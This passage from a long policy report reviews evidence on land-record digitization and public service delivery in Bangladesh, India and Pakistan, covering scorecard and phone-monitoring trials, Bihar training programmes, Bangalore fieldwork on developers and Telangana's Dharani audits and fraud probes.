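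Slow offices sped up without charging less. Fast offices stayed about as fast and charged 38 percent more, so they went from cheaper than the slow offices to more expensive. The 38 percent increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence that the two kinds of office responded differently is borderline.

### Why faster service did not reduce bribes

Most of the bribe money was probably for the approval itself rather than for speed, so faster service would not necessarily reduce bribes. When Mattsson's interviewers asked why people paid, 65 percent of the answers were along the lines of "to get the work done", and 12 percent mentioned speed. Applicants said the fastest realistic service was worth 2,189 taka to them, about a third of the typical bribe. Officials with scorecards could still refuse approval, and a rejection within 45 days counted as an application processed on time.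 Mattsson found some signs that fast offices with scorecards wrongly rejected more applications, perhaps because applicants would not pay the higher bribes.

Mattsson's explanation for the higher bribes is that officials limit what they ask for to protect their reputations. A good scorecard improves an official's standing, so he can risk looking a little more corrupt. Bad scorecards seem to have hurt careers. Among officials who started out in slow offices, those with scorecards were 17 percentage points less likely to have been promoted by March 2020, while good scorecards brought no clear benefit. The theory fits the results, but Mattsson developed it after the results contradicted the one he had registered in advance, so it needs a new test.

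Two additions to the trial made little difference. Some applicants got a leaflet saying that processing had become faster. They expected shorter waits but paid no less. Some officials received a ranking of 76 other offices, but it had no substantial effect on their speed.

Mattsson uses applicants' own valuations to estimate that the time saved was worth about US$9.7 million a year. The scorecards cost about US$40,000. The estimated increase in bribes is US$6.6 million a year, or US$2.1 million if calculated from the payments that people admitted making themselves. Mattsson finds no strong evidence that applicants were better or worse off on average. Applicants at slow offices got the extra speed, while those at fast offices paid the extra bribes. The main results don't compare richer and poorer applicants, so they don't show whether small owners bore most of that cost.

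### Phone calls to farmers in Telangana

In May 2018, Telangana started paying registered landholders Rs 4,000 per acre each season, using a land register it had just updated and digitized. Agricultural officers handed out the cheques at village meetings. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues tested whether officers would distribute the cheques better if they knew someone would check with the farmers, in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021).

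The researchers picked 122 of the state's 498 officers at random. The commissioner of agriculture told them by video that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers, ask whether and when the cheque had arrived, and send ratings to the officers and their superiors. The phone numbers came from the land register, which listed one for 61 percent of its entries. The researchers measured the results with bank records covering all 5.7 million farmers.

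Without monitoring, 69 percent of farmers cashed their cheques before the monsoon, when they needed money for seed and labour, and 83 percent eventually did. Monitoring raised these figures by 2.4 and 1.3 percentage points. The second increase means that 7.8 percent fewer farmers went without their money. The monitoring calls cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached a farmer.

The ratings themselves can't have caused the improvement, because by the time they went out, farmers had already cashed 95 percent of the cheques they would ever cash. Officers must have worked harder because they knew the ratings were coming. In other cases, officials may not know where the delays are. EDI, a research programme on economic development and institutions, describes a trial of PayDash, a tool that showed Indian officials which payments were pending and who was responsible for them. Processing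 times fell by 11 percent. Giving the tool to officials at one level of the hierarchy partly substituted for giving it to those at another, which suggests it helped by supplying missing information as well as by putting pressure on subordinates.

In Telangana, poorer farmers seem to have gained more from monitoring, at least in their chances of being paid at all.

| Size of landholding | Ever cashed a cheque, without monitoring | Change with monitoring |
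|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter (under 0.4 acres) | 68% | +2.2 points |
| Second quarter | 85% | +1.4 points |
| Third quarter | 88% | +1.1 points |
| Largest quarter (over 3.1 acres) | 89% | +0.7 points (no clear change) |

The gap between the smallest and largest owners is statistically significant, but the differences across all four groups, tested together, are not, so the pattern is only suggestive. Muralidharan and colleagues think larger owners whose cheques were late had the time, connections and motive to chase them, while many small owners gave up. This would also explain why monitoring helped all four groups about equally in getting paid before the monsoon.

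Although monitoring made delivery more equal, larger owners may still have received more of the extra money because the payment rule favoured them. Among 1,000 of the smallest owners, monitoring got about 22 more people paid, at no more than Rs 1,600 each, for a total of at most about Rs 35,000. Among 1,000 of the largest, it got about seven more people paid, if the estimate is right, but each received at least Rs 12,400, for a total of at least Rs 87,000. Monitoring couldn't help people who farmed land but were not registered as landholders.

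Monitoring had no effect on bribes, but only 2 percent of farmers reported paying one, so there was little to reduce. The cheques already had the farmer's name and the amount on them, so the officer had little to decide, much like a clerk printing a copy at a Bhoomi kiosk. An assistant commissioner in Bangladesh, by contrast, can turn an application down. The low bribe rate in Telangana is therefore no reason to expect phone calls to stop bribes for mutations.

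The researchers found no sign that officers neglected farmers whose phone numbers were not in the register. Waiting times fell more for these farmers than for those with a listed phone. The effect might have been bigger if more officers had been sure the programme was running in their area. Only 28 percent of the monitored officers who answered a survey were.

The ratings were too rough to use for punishing officers. In 31 percent of comparisons between two officers in the same district, the phone survey and the bank records ranked the two differently, mostly because the call centre had reached too few farmers per officer. Muralidharan and colleagues consider such data good enough for deciding whom to push harder, but perhaps not for promotions or suspensions.

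### Training villagers in Bihar

Gurstein argued that poorer people need help to benefit from open records. Nickow and Kumar tested one form of help with 900 smallholder households in 90 villages (*E-governance, land rights, and community mobilisation in Bihar, India*, 2021). Deshkal Society, a Delhi charity, set up groups in about half of the villages. According to the International Growth Centre's *Digital literacy, land rights, and agricultural productivity in Bihar*, group members learned to open digital land records, register complaints and file applications, and were then supposed to help their neighbours do the same.

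In a survey in late 2020, households in the trained villages reported using the internet about seven more times over the past year than households in the other villages, which reported 35 times. But they were no more likely to have used it for government benefits or for land matters, which 15 percent of households in the other villages had done. The extra use was apparently for something else, so it doesn't support the conclusion Nickow and Kumar draw from it, that small farmers are willing to use online government services. Some of it may have come from the programme's WhatsApp groups, which organizers relied on when the Covid-19 lockdown kept them out of the villages.

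Because of the lockdown, the trial also tested a much weaker programme than Deshkal had planned, and in some villages the survey followed almost immediately. The result is therefore weak evidence of what thorough training could achieve. Interviews with 14 farmers suggest that the records themselves are another obstacle. Most of the farmers had already visited the state's land records website and found it easy to use, but some villages' records were not fully online. Several farmers had also noticed errors, which training can help them find but an official still has to correct.

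An earlier trial with the same charity had a far larger effect. Bihar's law entitles poor rural households to title to the plot their house stands on, but almost none of the Scheduled Caste households in the study had it. *Organising for entitlement* (Nickow and Kumar, 2018) describes how Deshkal organized groups of about 20 villagers who helped their neighbours apply and then kept pressing officials to act. Two years later, 826 of 845 households in the villages with groups said they had title, compared with 27 of 848 in the other villages.

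People in the villages with groups were also much less likely to think they would need a broker to get government benefits. One man with a housing grant of Rs 50,000 said he had paid Rs 10,000 to the village head and Rs 2,000 for paperwork, and lost a few thousand more to a broker. The titles made families feel more secure, but the families did not invest more in their homes, mainly because they had no money to spend.

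Both sets of results rely on what households told interviewers, and Kumar was evaluating his own organization, since he is Deshkal's secretary. The earlier programme had two years of visits and sought a single document already guaranteed by law, while the later one covered a range of online services during a pandemic, so the contrast between them doesn't show that digital services are harder to improve than paper ones. The earlier programme and the yearly visits Subramanian and Kumar arranged in Karnataka both succeeded, which suggests that help works best when it continues until the official has made the change.

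### Longer trials

None of these studies followed land ownership for long. Telangana's bank records cover less than five months, and the digital training trial in Bihar lasted about a year. Mattsson's data cover mutation applications, so a developer's mutation approved in 30 days would count as good service even if the seller had signed under pressure. For privacy reasons, researchers couldn't see applicants' names, so they couldn't check whether the same buyers kept acquiring plots, though the government could because it has the names.

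Monitoring also depends on superiors who want the service to improve. Telangana's leaders had an election coming and a lot at stake in the payments. A superior who takes a share of the bribes could use the same data to see which subordinates are bringing in too little.

Newer trials may last long enough to show more about land itself. *State Reform and Women's Land Rights in Punjab, Pakistan* (Cheema, 2026) describes a study of about 3,750 women that is due to run until the end of 2028. Most women listed as heirs in Punjab's land record still own land jointly, with no separate plot marked out as theirs. Some households are getting visits that explain women's rights and how to divide the land, and the researchers will track whether partition cases move forward. *Gender Equality, Land Rights and Public Service Delivery in Senegal* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a trial within Senegal's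 new land registration programme, which began in October 2024 and is due to run for six years.

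## Fieldwork on developers, brokers and disputed plots in Karnataka and Tamil Nadu

The strongest case that digitization served large buyers comes from researchers who worked on the outskirts of Bangalore soon after Bhoomi opened. They described developers who used the database to find owners they could pressure into selling, and poorer residents who struggled to defend claims that the database left out. Their account is detailed and mostly believable. But they did not count the plots people lost, and land around Bangalore was becoming so valuable that developers would probably have come to these villages anyway.

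### What the Bangalore researchers found

The best-known study is by Solomon Benjamin, Bhuvaneswari Raman and two colleagues, who worked between 2003 and 2005 in areas just outside city limits in six districts. They published a first report in 2005, but critics of open data usually cite the 2007 version. According to the study, as Slee quotes it, digitization led to more corruption, more bribes and slower land transactions, and helped "very large players" to "capture vast quantities of land" during Bangalore's boom.

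*Open government data study* (Wright, Prakash and colleagues, 2010) quotes the team as saying that there was very little corruption before Bhoomi, and that it was now "cumulative at various levels, and of a much higher amount". The claim about the past is hard to believe, because the LBSNAA survey found that nobody in Gulbarga got a mutation under the paper system without paying a bribe. The claim about higher amounts may well be right for the outskirts of Bangalore, where officials were approving changes to much more valuable land. It doesn't contradict the kiosk surveys, which were mostly about copies of records.

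In her 2012 article, which draws on this fieldwork, Raman calls developers a "dominant clientele" for RTCs at Bangalore's land offices and on the revenue department's websites. She gives no search counts, so it is unclear whether developers made most of the searches or were just the most noticeable users.

### From a survey number to a sale

Every plot has a survey number that links its record to a place on the map. A developer who knows the number can get the RTC and learn the terms on which someone holds the land and whether it is in dispute.

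The invented example of a buyer screening 2,000 plots covered only the search. The fieldwork also covers how developers then acquired the land. According to Raman, they combined the records with money, physical force and information about family crises to make owners sell. Suppose an RTC shows a court case between two brothers, and a local broker knows that one of them has hospital bills. The developer can buy out that brother cheaply and then outlast the other in court. The developer would need the record to find the dispute among hundreds of plots, and the broker to know which brother to approach.

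This helps explain why large firms wanted open records more than small ones did. Until the mid-1990s, Raman writes, small developers dominated Bangalore's property market and relied on knowing local families and their histories. The large firms that arrived later had access to capital markets in India and abroad but lacked this local knowledge, and a database gave them part of it.

Many poor residents held land through a power of attorney, a holder's certificate, or an agreement signed on stamped paper in front of village elders. In the second part of her argument, Raman writes that after Bhoomi, courts accepted only the digital RTC as legal proof of a claim, so they might disregard these papers. She also says that the database had fewer categories of tenure than the paper records, so some claims disappeared when staff entered the data.

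Raman probably overstates the legal change, since the digital RTC is still only presumptive. But the practical change could still be large, because someone whose name is in the database can print proof for Rs 15, while someone with an agreement on stamped paper has to persuade a judge.

Third, she argues that decisions moved to officials whom the poor could not easily reach. A family with a problem used to approach the village accountant, often through a neighbour or a member of the panchayat, the elected village council. Under Bhoomi, correcting an entry meant repeated trips to government offices and, according to Raman, bribes to senior officials. Many people therefore left mistakes in names and areas uncorrected. She argues that senior officials were also closer to the large developers, and that the campaign against corruption had left the officials' power unchecked.

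Village accountants did not reliably help the poor, though, and landlords could reach them at least as easily as labourers could. Raman argues that poor people had learned to bargain with these officials and had nobody similar to bargain with under the new system, but she says she isn't defending the officials.

### New kiosks and new brokers

In 2006, Karnataka tried to bring the service closer to villages with the Nemmadi kiosks. A private company ran them, and they issued RTCs and the personal records people needed for welfare programmes. *Interacting with the state via ICTs* (Raman and Bawa, 2012) reports fieldwork from 2010 and 2011 in rural districts just outside Bangalore.

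Better-off users and panchayat members found the kiosks convenient. Landless labourers did not benefit, and many had never heard of the kiosks. Applicants needed so many supporting documents that they turned to brokers, including local politicians and activists. Kiosk operators became brokers too, because they knew the officials who still had to verify each applicant, and for a fee they could speed up a request. Village accountants rarely visited the villages any more, since they regarded delivering records as the computer system's job.

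The evidence for the finding about labourers is indirect. Raman and Bawa attribute it to interviews with education officials, panchayat members and local leaders, who may not have known what labourers thought of the kiosks. Labourers without land also had no RTC to collect, so the finding matters more for the welfare records, which these labourers did need.

Raman and Bawa are more convincing about where the errors came from. The manual records differed by region and used different units, but the database had one standard format, so typists had to convert the measurements to metric units themselves. Adapting the software to each region would have been expensive. Village accountants and revenue inspectors, who knew the land best, could no longer correct the mistakes.

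Some respondents said that open records weakened their position when they bargained with powerful estate agents. This is some of the most direct evidence for the case against Bhoomi, since it comes from people who might have to sell. But Raman doesn't say how many felt this way or whether any had sold for less as a result.

Technology companies also gained. According to Raman, the firm that digitized Bangalore's land titles went on to digitize survey maps and was lobbying for contracts in 18 districts and other departments.

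### Three acres at Marakkanam

Marakkanam is a small town near Chennai, in the neighbouring state of Tamil Nadu. Land there has been in high demand since 2000 and cost Rs 300,000 to Rs 500,000 an acre at the time of Raman's research. A man from the Mudaliar caste, which owned most of the town's land until the late 1990s, controls about three acres at the edge of a protected forest and has a title in his name. Dalits (members of castes once treated as untouchable) who live next to the forest say he took the land bit by bit and used his caste's influence in the panchayat office to get it recorded.

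The Dalits' best evidence was old survey books and diaries from the traditional village accountant, which showed the three acres as part of the forest. They got these through family ties and contacts in the panchayat office. They also asked the Forest Department for its old maps under the Right to Information Act, India's freedom of information law. The department gave evasive answers, and officials said they could not disprove the man's claim with the records they had. In 2006, the group's leader was attacked, allegedly by the man who held the land. The dispute was still going on when Raman wrote about it.

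Slee tells a stronger version of this story, in which the Dalits' claim was "sunk" because Tamil Nadu made digitized records the only admissible evidence. Raman's article doesn't support this. She attributes the rule about evidence to Bhoomi, in Karnataka, and doesn't mention a court rejecting the Dalits' claim.

The case is weak evidence about digitization, because the panchayat office issued the disputed title on paper in the 1970s, when upper-caste members dominated the office. The Forest Department held the Dalits back by failing to release its old maps, so they might have gained from more openness. Raman doubts that releasing every record would settle the dispute, since somebody would still have to decide which one counts. That is a good reason to worry when a state declares one record authoritative, as Karnataka did.

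The Dalits had the accountant's papers for years before they challenged the title. Raman thinks they acted when they did because they had begun to win power locally. Voters had been electing Dalit candidates to the panchayat since 1995. Better-off people have used the information law too, to demand that the state enforce city plans and evict slum dwellers. Where such demands were less visible, poor residents had been able to ask politicians to delay evictions.

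### Old disputes in a new database

*Indian land program shows tech's limits*, a 2012 Associated Press investigation, reported that Karnataka's land disputes had simply moved from paper into the database. Yashoda Puttappa, a land rights activist, said that a wealthy upper-caste neighbour had illegally taken four acres from her grandfather in the 1940s as supposed repayment of a loan. Bhoomi listed the land under the neighbour's name, and she expected this to make it harder to recover. She also thought the system was good at preventing new disputes because it made documents harder to forge.

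In Karadigere Kaval, a village 85 kilometres from Bangalore, the government gave land to hundreds of Dalit families in 1952. Many left because of drought, and upper-caste families later said they had bought some of the plots. Three Dalits died in a fight over the land in 1980. According to the villagers, a court ruled in their favour in 2002, but when a 65-year-old widow named Gangarangamma checked her record at the Bhoomi office, it listed her four acres as government land. Officials kept promising to correct it. The state had failed to update its database after the court decision, and no developer was involved.

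Goutham Venki's successful lawsuit over his great-grandfather's land shows how open records can help and where they fall short. The Associated Press reports that he needed the loan shark's money to bribe officials to put the land back in his name. A month later the developer who had bought the land appealed, and the case was still open in 2012. The court was willing to look beyond the RTC, but changing the entry still depended on officials who wanted bribes.

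A government minister criticized the project as "garbage in, garbage out" while presenting it with a United Nations award. "We all knew it was garbage," Chawla told the reporters about the data, but he argued that cleaning the records first would have taken so long that new errors would have piled up. He expected sales to correct the records gradually and said that this could take another 30 years.

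It was reasonable to digitize first, since farmers got cheap copies years earlier. Owners with accurate records benefited immediately, as did people who had obtained land by fraud before 2000. But families who had lost land to an earlier fraud had to wait, and a later sale could make their position worse by bringing in a buyer with money to defend the title. The Associated Press chose a few striking cases, so its report can't show how common this was.

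### Landlords who checked the cultivator column

Bhoomi could also help landowners against their tenants in places far from any property boom. *Enactment of Technology Structures in ICT4D Projects* (Prakash and De, 2007) draws on about 160 interviews with farmers, labourers, lenders, officials and activists in two districts, chosen because their land had different histories. In Mandya, between Bangalore and Mysore, farmers had mostly held land directly from the state and paid tax on it themselves. Koppal, in the north, had belonged to a hereditary estate whose holders collected the tax and left the farming to tenants.

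| | Mandya | Koppal |
|---|---|---|
| Landholdings | 490,000 | 200,000 |
| Holdings under one hectare | almost 80% | 25% |
| Farm credit cooperatives, 2005 | 237 | 94 |
| Kiosk transactions, 2001 to May 2006 | 1.84 million | 0.83 million |
| Transactions per landholding | about 3.8 | about 4.2 |
| Main reason for getting an RTC | bank loans | checking for unwelcome entries |

In Mandya, people used the RTC much as Bhoomi's designers had hoped. Small farmers used it to get loans, buy subsidized seed, sell sugarcane to the local factory, and stand surety for someone's bail. They had already used the paper version for loans, so the kiosks mainly made an existing practice easier.

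In Koppal, many landowners still leased out land, although reforms in the 1970s had made tenancy illegal. A tenant whose name appears in the RTC's cultivator column has a stronger claim to the land, so landowners got a new copy of the record at least once a year to check that no tenant was listed. One schoolteacher with about two hectares didn't care about misspelled names or wrong crops in his RTC, as long as it named him as the cultivator.

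The RTC was no use to his tenants. Even many owners in Koppal preferred to borrow from the traders who bought their crops, because they knew the traders and because some neighbours had been forced to sell land to repay bank loans.

In Koppal, some kiosk use helped landowners get around a law meant to protect tenants. Kiosk statistics alone would miss this and make the two districts look equally successful. Landowners had colluded with village officers over the cultivator column before Bhoomi, which gave them a cheap way to check the record without having to trust the accountant. Prakash and De did not measure whether more tenants lost their claims as a result, but their study shows that the conflict of interest over open records exists even without developers or rising city prices.

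### The database and the land boom

The Bangalore fieldwork is harder to interpret because so much else was changing. Benjamin's team worked at the edge of cities, where developers had most to gain. That was a sensible place to look for land capture, but the results are weak evidence about the rest of Karnataka. Raman writes that the researchers interviewed people including officials, residents and activists, but doesn't say how many there were or how the team found them. If activists introduced the researchers to residents, the sample would contain too many people in disputes.

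The team also could not compare their findings with outskirts that still used paper records, because every taluk in Karnataka had switched to Bhoomi by the time the fieldwork began. A boom in land prices could have produced much of what they saw, even without digitization. For example, if officials typically ask for 1 percent of a plot's value to approve a mutation, the bribe rises from Rs 10,000 to Rs 30,000 when the plot's price rises from Rs 1 million to Rs 3 million. Higher prices would also bring more developers, more threats and more lawsuits over old claims.

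Developers had other ways to profit. Vaishnav and Kapur (2012), in *Builders, Politicians, Friends Forever?*, argue that India's corrupt land deals are not new and that election finance ties builders to politicians. Raman describes a firm in Gurgaon, near Delhi, that bought land long before the city reached it and then lobbied for a highway to run past its properties. Such a firm gains from influence over planning, whatever the condition of the land records.

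Raman also reports that a retired senior official told her privately that an infrastructure company had lobbied for Bhoomi because it was having trouble acquiring land. This account is second-hand. According to Prakash and De, the central government began computerizing land records in 1988–89, and Karnataka made its first attempt in 1991. Large developers arrived in Bangalore several years later, so they can't have started the project, but they may have helped the third attempt, which began in 1999, to succeed.

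Powerful buyers don't always want clear records. *Uncertain Grounds*, Cowan's study of surveyors and revenue officials in Gurgaon, found that powerful groups used digital tools to settle property claims flexibly, exploiting conflicting documents. If that also happened around Bangalore, connected developers could have gained from clear records on some plots and confused ones on others. *Illegible Claims, Legal Titles, and the Worlding of Bangalore* (Benjamin and Raman, 2011) describes an ongoing contest over land in which ordinary people, including poorer residents, used their own practices to confront elites who were using new legal and digital systems.

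Nobody counted the plots, which is the most serious gap in the evidence. "Vast quantities of land" could mean a few hundred acres or tens of thousands, and some of the sellers may have been happy with the price. The fieldwork makes it likely that some developers used Bhoomi to find vulnerable owners, but it can't show how many owners lost land they would otherwise have kept.

### What defenders and critics say to each other

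Bhoomi's defenders can reply that powerful people were taking land long before anyone digitized the records. Puttappa's family lost its land in the 1940s, and the Marakkanam title dates from the 1970s. Raman accepts that estate agents captured land information before the records opened, but argues that opening the information did more harm than it would have done earlier because competition for land had grown so much since the 1990s.

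This is a good answer, but it changes the claim. The boom becomes a condition for the harm rather than an alternative explanation to the database. If so, Bhoomi should have done much less damage through land sales in a place like Koppal than on the edge of Bangalore, which nobody has tested.

Wright and colleagues accept that Benjamin's team found a real problem but reject the team's remedies as impractical. They argue that neither more nor less transparency would solve it, because the harm comes from what people do with the data. They would instead protect people at other points, such as when land is bought. That could help an owner whom a developer is pressuring to sell, but not people like the Dalits in Marakkanam, who would not be a party to the sale because the record names somebody else.

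Davies and Chattapadhyay (2019), in *Open Data and Land Ownership*, call Bhoomi an "iconic" case in debates about open data, but they think openness was arguably a secondary problem. In their view, the main problem was that the state recorded only some kinds of land rights and moved decisions to higher levels of government. A closed database with the same design would have had both problems.

If they are right, Karnataka could have kept copies cheap and still reduced the harm by recording more kinds of claims and letting local offices correct mistakes. It could also have limited what strangers saw. New Zealand publishes plot boundaries freely but makes people accept a separate licence for data that includes owners' names. A similar rule in Karnataka would have slowed a large firm searching from the city, but not a broker in the village, who would already know who owned each field.

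## Tenants left out and entries altered in Telangana's Dharani system

Telangana, which was part of Andhra Pradesh until 2014, recorded fewer kinds of claims to land, whereas Bhoomi's critics had wanted more. In 2017 it began rewriting its village records and dropped the column that named whoever was farming each plot. A year later it started paying landowners, but not their tenants, a fixed sum for every acre in the new records.

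Telangana's government has also accused the party it replaced of tampering with land records. That party moved the records to a portal called Dharani in October 2020 and lost power in December 2023. The new government says insiders used the portal to steal land on a huge scale. Auditors and police have found signs of fraud. As of early December 2026, newspapers had reported arrests but no convictions.

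### One name per plot

The old village record had one column for the registered holder of a plot and another for the person in possession of it, who was often a tenant. From September 2017, revenue staff reviewed the records village by village. They put entries they considered clear in Part A and disputed ones in Part B, and gave the Part A holders new passbooks. The revised records no longer had a column for the person in possession.

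K. Chandrashekar Rao, then chief minister, argued that tenants change from year to year and that naming them in the record would cause trouble for owners. This conflict is real. Landowners in Koppal, Karnataka, got a new copy of the RTC every year to make sure it named no tenant. Telangana's landowners no longer had to check, because Dharani left tenants out.

The change may even have helped some tenants find land. Beg's results from Pakistan's Punjab suggest that owners rent out more land when they are less afraid of losing it. But Punjab's patwaris kept reporting who farmed each plot, so tenants stayed in the records as renting grew. In Telangana, a tenant who wants a crop loan, insurance or compensation after a flood has to prove that he farms land the database lists only under someone else's name.

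According to *8-lakh acre gap found in land record, Dharani*, an early 2025 report in Deccan Chronicle, the records relied mainly on a survey that began in 1936, and officials loaded them without resurveying the fields or checking the records on the ground.

Dharani also changed how people sell farmland. Under a 2020 law, the buyer and seller book a slot online and go to the tahsildar, who registers the deed and updates the record in the same sitting. Bhoomi's original procedure took at least 30 days because officials had to notify everyone with an interest in the plot. Telangana's procedure removes the wait, so officials can no longer charge people to end it. It also removes the notice, so a co-owner or an heir may not learn that someone is selling the land.

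Mistakes became harder to correct after the 2020 law abolished the revenue courts, where officials had heard disputes over entries. An owner whose name was missing could apply through the portal, usually for a decision by the district collector, or sue in a civil court. The state had about 7.5 million landholders in 33 districts, or some 226,000 per collector on average. If 2 percent of them had an error in their records, the average collector would have about 4,500 cases to handle in addition to running the district.

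A new law in December 2024 restored appeals within the revenue department, and a new portal, Bhu Bharati, opened in April 2025. However, Telangana Today's *State Cabinet orders SET probe into Dharani and Bhu Bharathi portals* (2026) reports that the state kept Dharani with modifications and cut its 32 modules (separate forms for different kinds of request) to six.

### Paying by the recorded acre

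The payment scheme, Rythu Bandhu, began in May 2018 at Rs 4,000 per acre each season and later rose to Rs 5,000. Muralidharan and colleagues tested their phone monitoring on its first cheques. The scheme had no acreage limit, and owners did not have to farm the land themselves. In January 2025, the new government replaced it with Rythu Bharosa, which pays Rs 6,000 per acre each season but only for land that can be cultivated.

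The table gives the payment for a year with two seasons.

| | Rythu Bandhu, 2018 rate | Rythu Bandhu, later rate | Rythu Bharosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of 2 acres | Rs 16,000 | Rs 20,000 | Rs 24,000 |
| Owner of 20 acres | Rs 160,000 | Rs 200,000 | Rs 240,000 |
| Tenant farming 20 acres, owning none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A woman who owns two acres and rents three more from a neighbour is paid only for the two she owns, and the neighbour is paid for the other three. He has little reason to pass the money on as lower rent, because he would receive the same amount if he farmed the three acres himself or, under Rythu Bandhu, left them uncultivated.

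Most landholders in Telangana have little land, and a payment per acre gives the most money to those with the most land. In Muralidharan and colleagues' 2018 data, the smallest quarter of landholders had less than 0.4 acres each and the largest quarter had more than 3.1. Deccan Chronicle's *BRS Govt Gave Rs 25,672 Cr Rythu Bandhu Benefits to Non-Farm Lands* puts the state's farmland at 15.7 million acres and the number of owners at 7.46 million, an average of 2.1 acres each. Together, these figures imply that the smallest quarter were due less than 5 percent of the money and the largest quarter at least 37 percent. The largest quarter's true share was probably well above that, since the calculation assumes they each had only 3.1 acres. These limits are approximate because the two sets of figures come from different years.

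Among owners, the scheme was as unequal as landholding. Excluding tenants was a separate choice. WebJosh's *Telangana government starts exercise to identify genuine beneficiaries of Rythu Bharosa* says that big landowners benefited while the previous government excluded tenants completely. The Congress party, which won the 2023 election, had promised to pay tenants too, but the scheme it introduced in 2025 still paid the registered holder. By then the state had deleted the column that recorded tenants, so it had no current list of them.

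The agriculture department calculated that Rs 257 billion of the Rs 805 billion paid in 12 instalments, or 32 percent, went to land that was not being farmed, including housing developments, industrial sites, roads and hillocks. That share looks too high. In Rangareddy district, next to Hyderabad, where owners had converted land to resorts, petrol stations and villas, officials found that 52,000 of 685,000 acres, or 7.6 percent, were ineligible, according to Deccan Chronicle. In Sangareddy, another district near the city, the share was 2 percent. Telangana as a whole is unlikely to have four times Rangareddy's share of converted land. The department may have counted ordinary farmland that lay fallow for a season, which would make its total a poor measure of abuse.

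Even so, the Rangareddy finding helps show who gained. Owners of converted land near Hyderabad tend to be much richer than the average farmer, and they kept collecting payments because Dharani still listed their land as agricultural. Bhoomi has the same kind of outdated entry, but in Telangana owners received Rs 10,000 a year for each acre affected.

Owners also collected money for land that did not exist. When a family divides plot 45, the pieces become 45/1, 45/2 and so on, and their areas should add up to the area of the original plot. Revenue officials had created extra sub-numbers, so the recorded parts of a ten-acre plot might add up to thirteen acres. Officials compared Dharani with the old settlement register for certain districts and found 3.28 million acres in the database and 2.70 million in the register. If owners had claimed for all the excess at Rs 5,000 an acre, it would have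 cost the state about Rs 2.9 billion a season. Deccan Chronicle reports that such payments continued under both governments. Checking whether the parts of a plot exceed the whole is much easier in a database than on paper, so the state could have done it before making any payments.

### What the audits counted

Chandrashekar Rao's party, now called the Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS), had promoted Dharani as protection against corrupt officials. A year after taking power, the Congress government ordered a forensic audit, which examines the data a system leaves behind to find out who changed what and when. Deccan Chronicle's *Dharani Probes Pile Up, but No Action Yet* (2026) reports that the Kerala Security Audit and Assurance Centre, an agency from outside the state, began work in two constituencies, Siddipet and Sircilla, in May 2025 and submitted its first report that November.

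The two places were not typical. Deccan Chronicle's *22 Lakh Acres Gone Missing Under BRS Regime* describes them as strongholds of the BRS leaders T. Harish Rao and K.T. Rama Rao, and Congress ministers had already singled them out. Starting there is reasonable if the aim is to catch particular people, but the results can't be scaled up to the rest of Telangana.

In January 2026, the revenue minister, Ponguleti Srinivas Reddy, said that the pilot had confirmed serious irregularities and that audits would follow in the other 31 districts. Deccan Chronicle's *Dharani Scam* lists figures that officials gave him at the time. Dharani had recorded 3.5 million transactions, and a first check found discrepancies in 4,848 of them, or about one in 720. Nearly Rs 40 million in payments linked to 1,109 documents had not reached the government. The figures don't show how many of the discrepancies involved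 a wrong owner. They also seem to cover more than the pilot, since the criminal cases listed, against 48 people, were spread over nine districts.

The minister ordered a code audit on 18 February. A forensic audit can show that a login changed an entry at a certain time, while a code audit examines whether the program would allow such a change without permission or without a trace. Deccan Chronicle's *Ponguleti Orders Code Audit of Dharani Portal* reports that the order followed from preliminary findings that weaknesses identified in an earlier security audit remained despite being reported as fixed, data on suspicious transactions had become inaccessible, and certain logins had been deleted.

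If those findings are correct, they limit what any later investigation can prove, because the missing logins may be the only link between a changed entry and a person. The minister called the flaws deliberate. NewsMeter's *Systemic irregularities in Dharani portal* (2026) reports that he also blamed the decision to hand maintenance to a foreign firm, Terrasis. But he spoke before the code audit, and careless programming can produce much the same flaws as deliberate tampering. Ordinary staff turnover also leads to deleted logins.

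The auditors delivered another report in early July, which reportedly flagged more than 10,000 suspicious transactions. On 17 July the cabinet decided to set up a Special Enquiry Team. Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Cabinet Forms SET to Probe Dharani Irregularities* (2026) says the team will investigate suspicious registrations, mutations and changes to records under both portals. The team's head, Charu Sinha, runs the state's Criminal Investigation Department and its anti-corruption bureau. In early August, Deccan Chronicle reported that the team had no deadline and that the audit had not yet led to action against any revenue official, BRS leader or company.

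The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reports that 15 CID teams raided places in and around Hyderabad in November, questioned portal operators and private individuals, and reportedly arrested four people. The number of suspicious transactions had grown by then, and two weeks later the newspaper said that the CID was examining 22,000 of them.

That would be about 0.6 percent of the 3.5 million transactions. The figure could include clerical errors, unpaid fees and thefts of very valuable land, and without a breakdown it gives little indication of how many owners lost anything.

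### Names changed through someone else's login

The most detailed allegation about a changed owner concerns Bhu Bharati, the portal that was meant to fix Dharani. The recorded owner of land worth about Rs 900 million at Kollur was changed in its database. Such a mutation needs the approval of the revenue divisional officer, who ranks between the tahsildar and the collector, but this one reportedly went through without the officer's knowledge. Andhrajyothy says the CID is investigating misused operator logins and changes that followed planned logins at night, and is checking other mutations in Yadadri Bhuvanagiri district. Police have made some arrests in the Kollur case.

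If the account is right, someone with an operator's password or access to the operator's computer could have committed the fraud without a corrupt senior official. In the Karnataka cases, the accused was usually the official responsible for keeping or approving the record. An operator ranks much lower, earns far less, and would have no legal say over who owns a plot. Requiring a superior's approval is supposed to prevent this kind of fraud, but it works only if the software blocks changes that lack that approval.

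The same method was used in Andhra Pradesh, where police arrested four people in November 2026 over altered entries in the state's land database. According to Andhrajyothy, the case involved 6.55 acres in Prakasam district and the user ID of an official at NIC, the central government's computing agency. NIC now also runs Bhu Bharati. Moving the portal from a private firm to a public agency may improve its security, but people with privileged access could still misuse it.

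Insiders have also been accused of fraud outside the database. Telangana Today's *Karimnagar* (2024) reports the arrest of a former Dharani coordinator, one of 12 people accused of occupying land with forged documents. Police had already arrested a former tahsildar in the same case. The alleged fraud began with paper documents, so a more secure login system might not have stopped it.

Telangana Today's *Bhu Bharati portal faces scrutiny as Telangana orders security overhaul* (2026) describes complaints that valuable plots passed to other people overnight. Officials told the minister that Bhu Bharati was vulnerable because it used technology similar to Dharani's, and the government asked NIC to build a new system. Telangana Today is close to the BRS and has a reason to play up the new portal's failures, but the admission that the portal was vulnerable came from the government's own officials.

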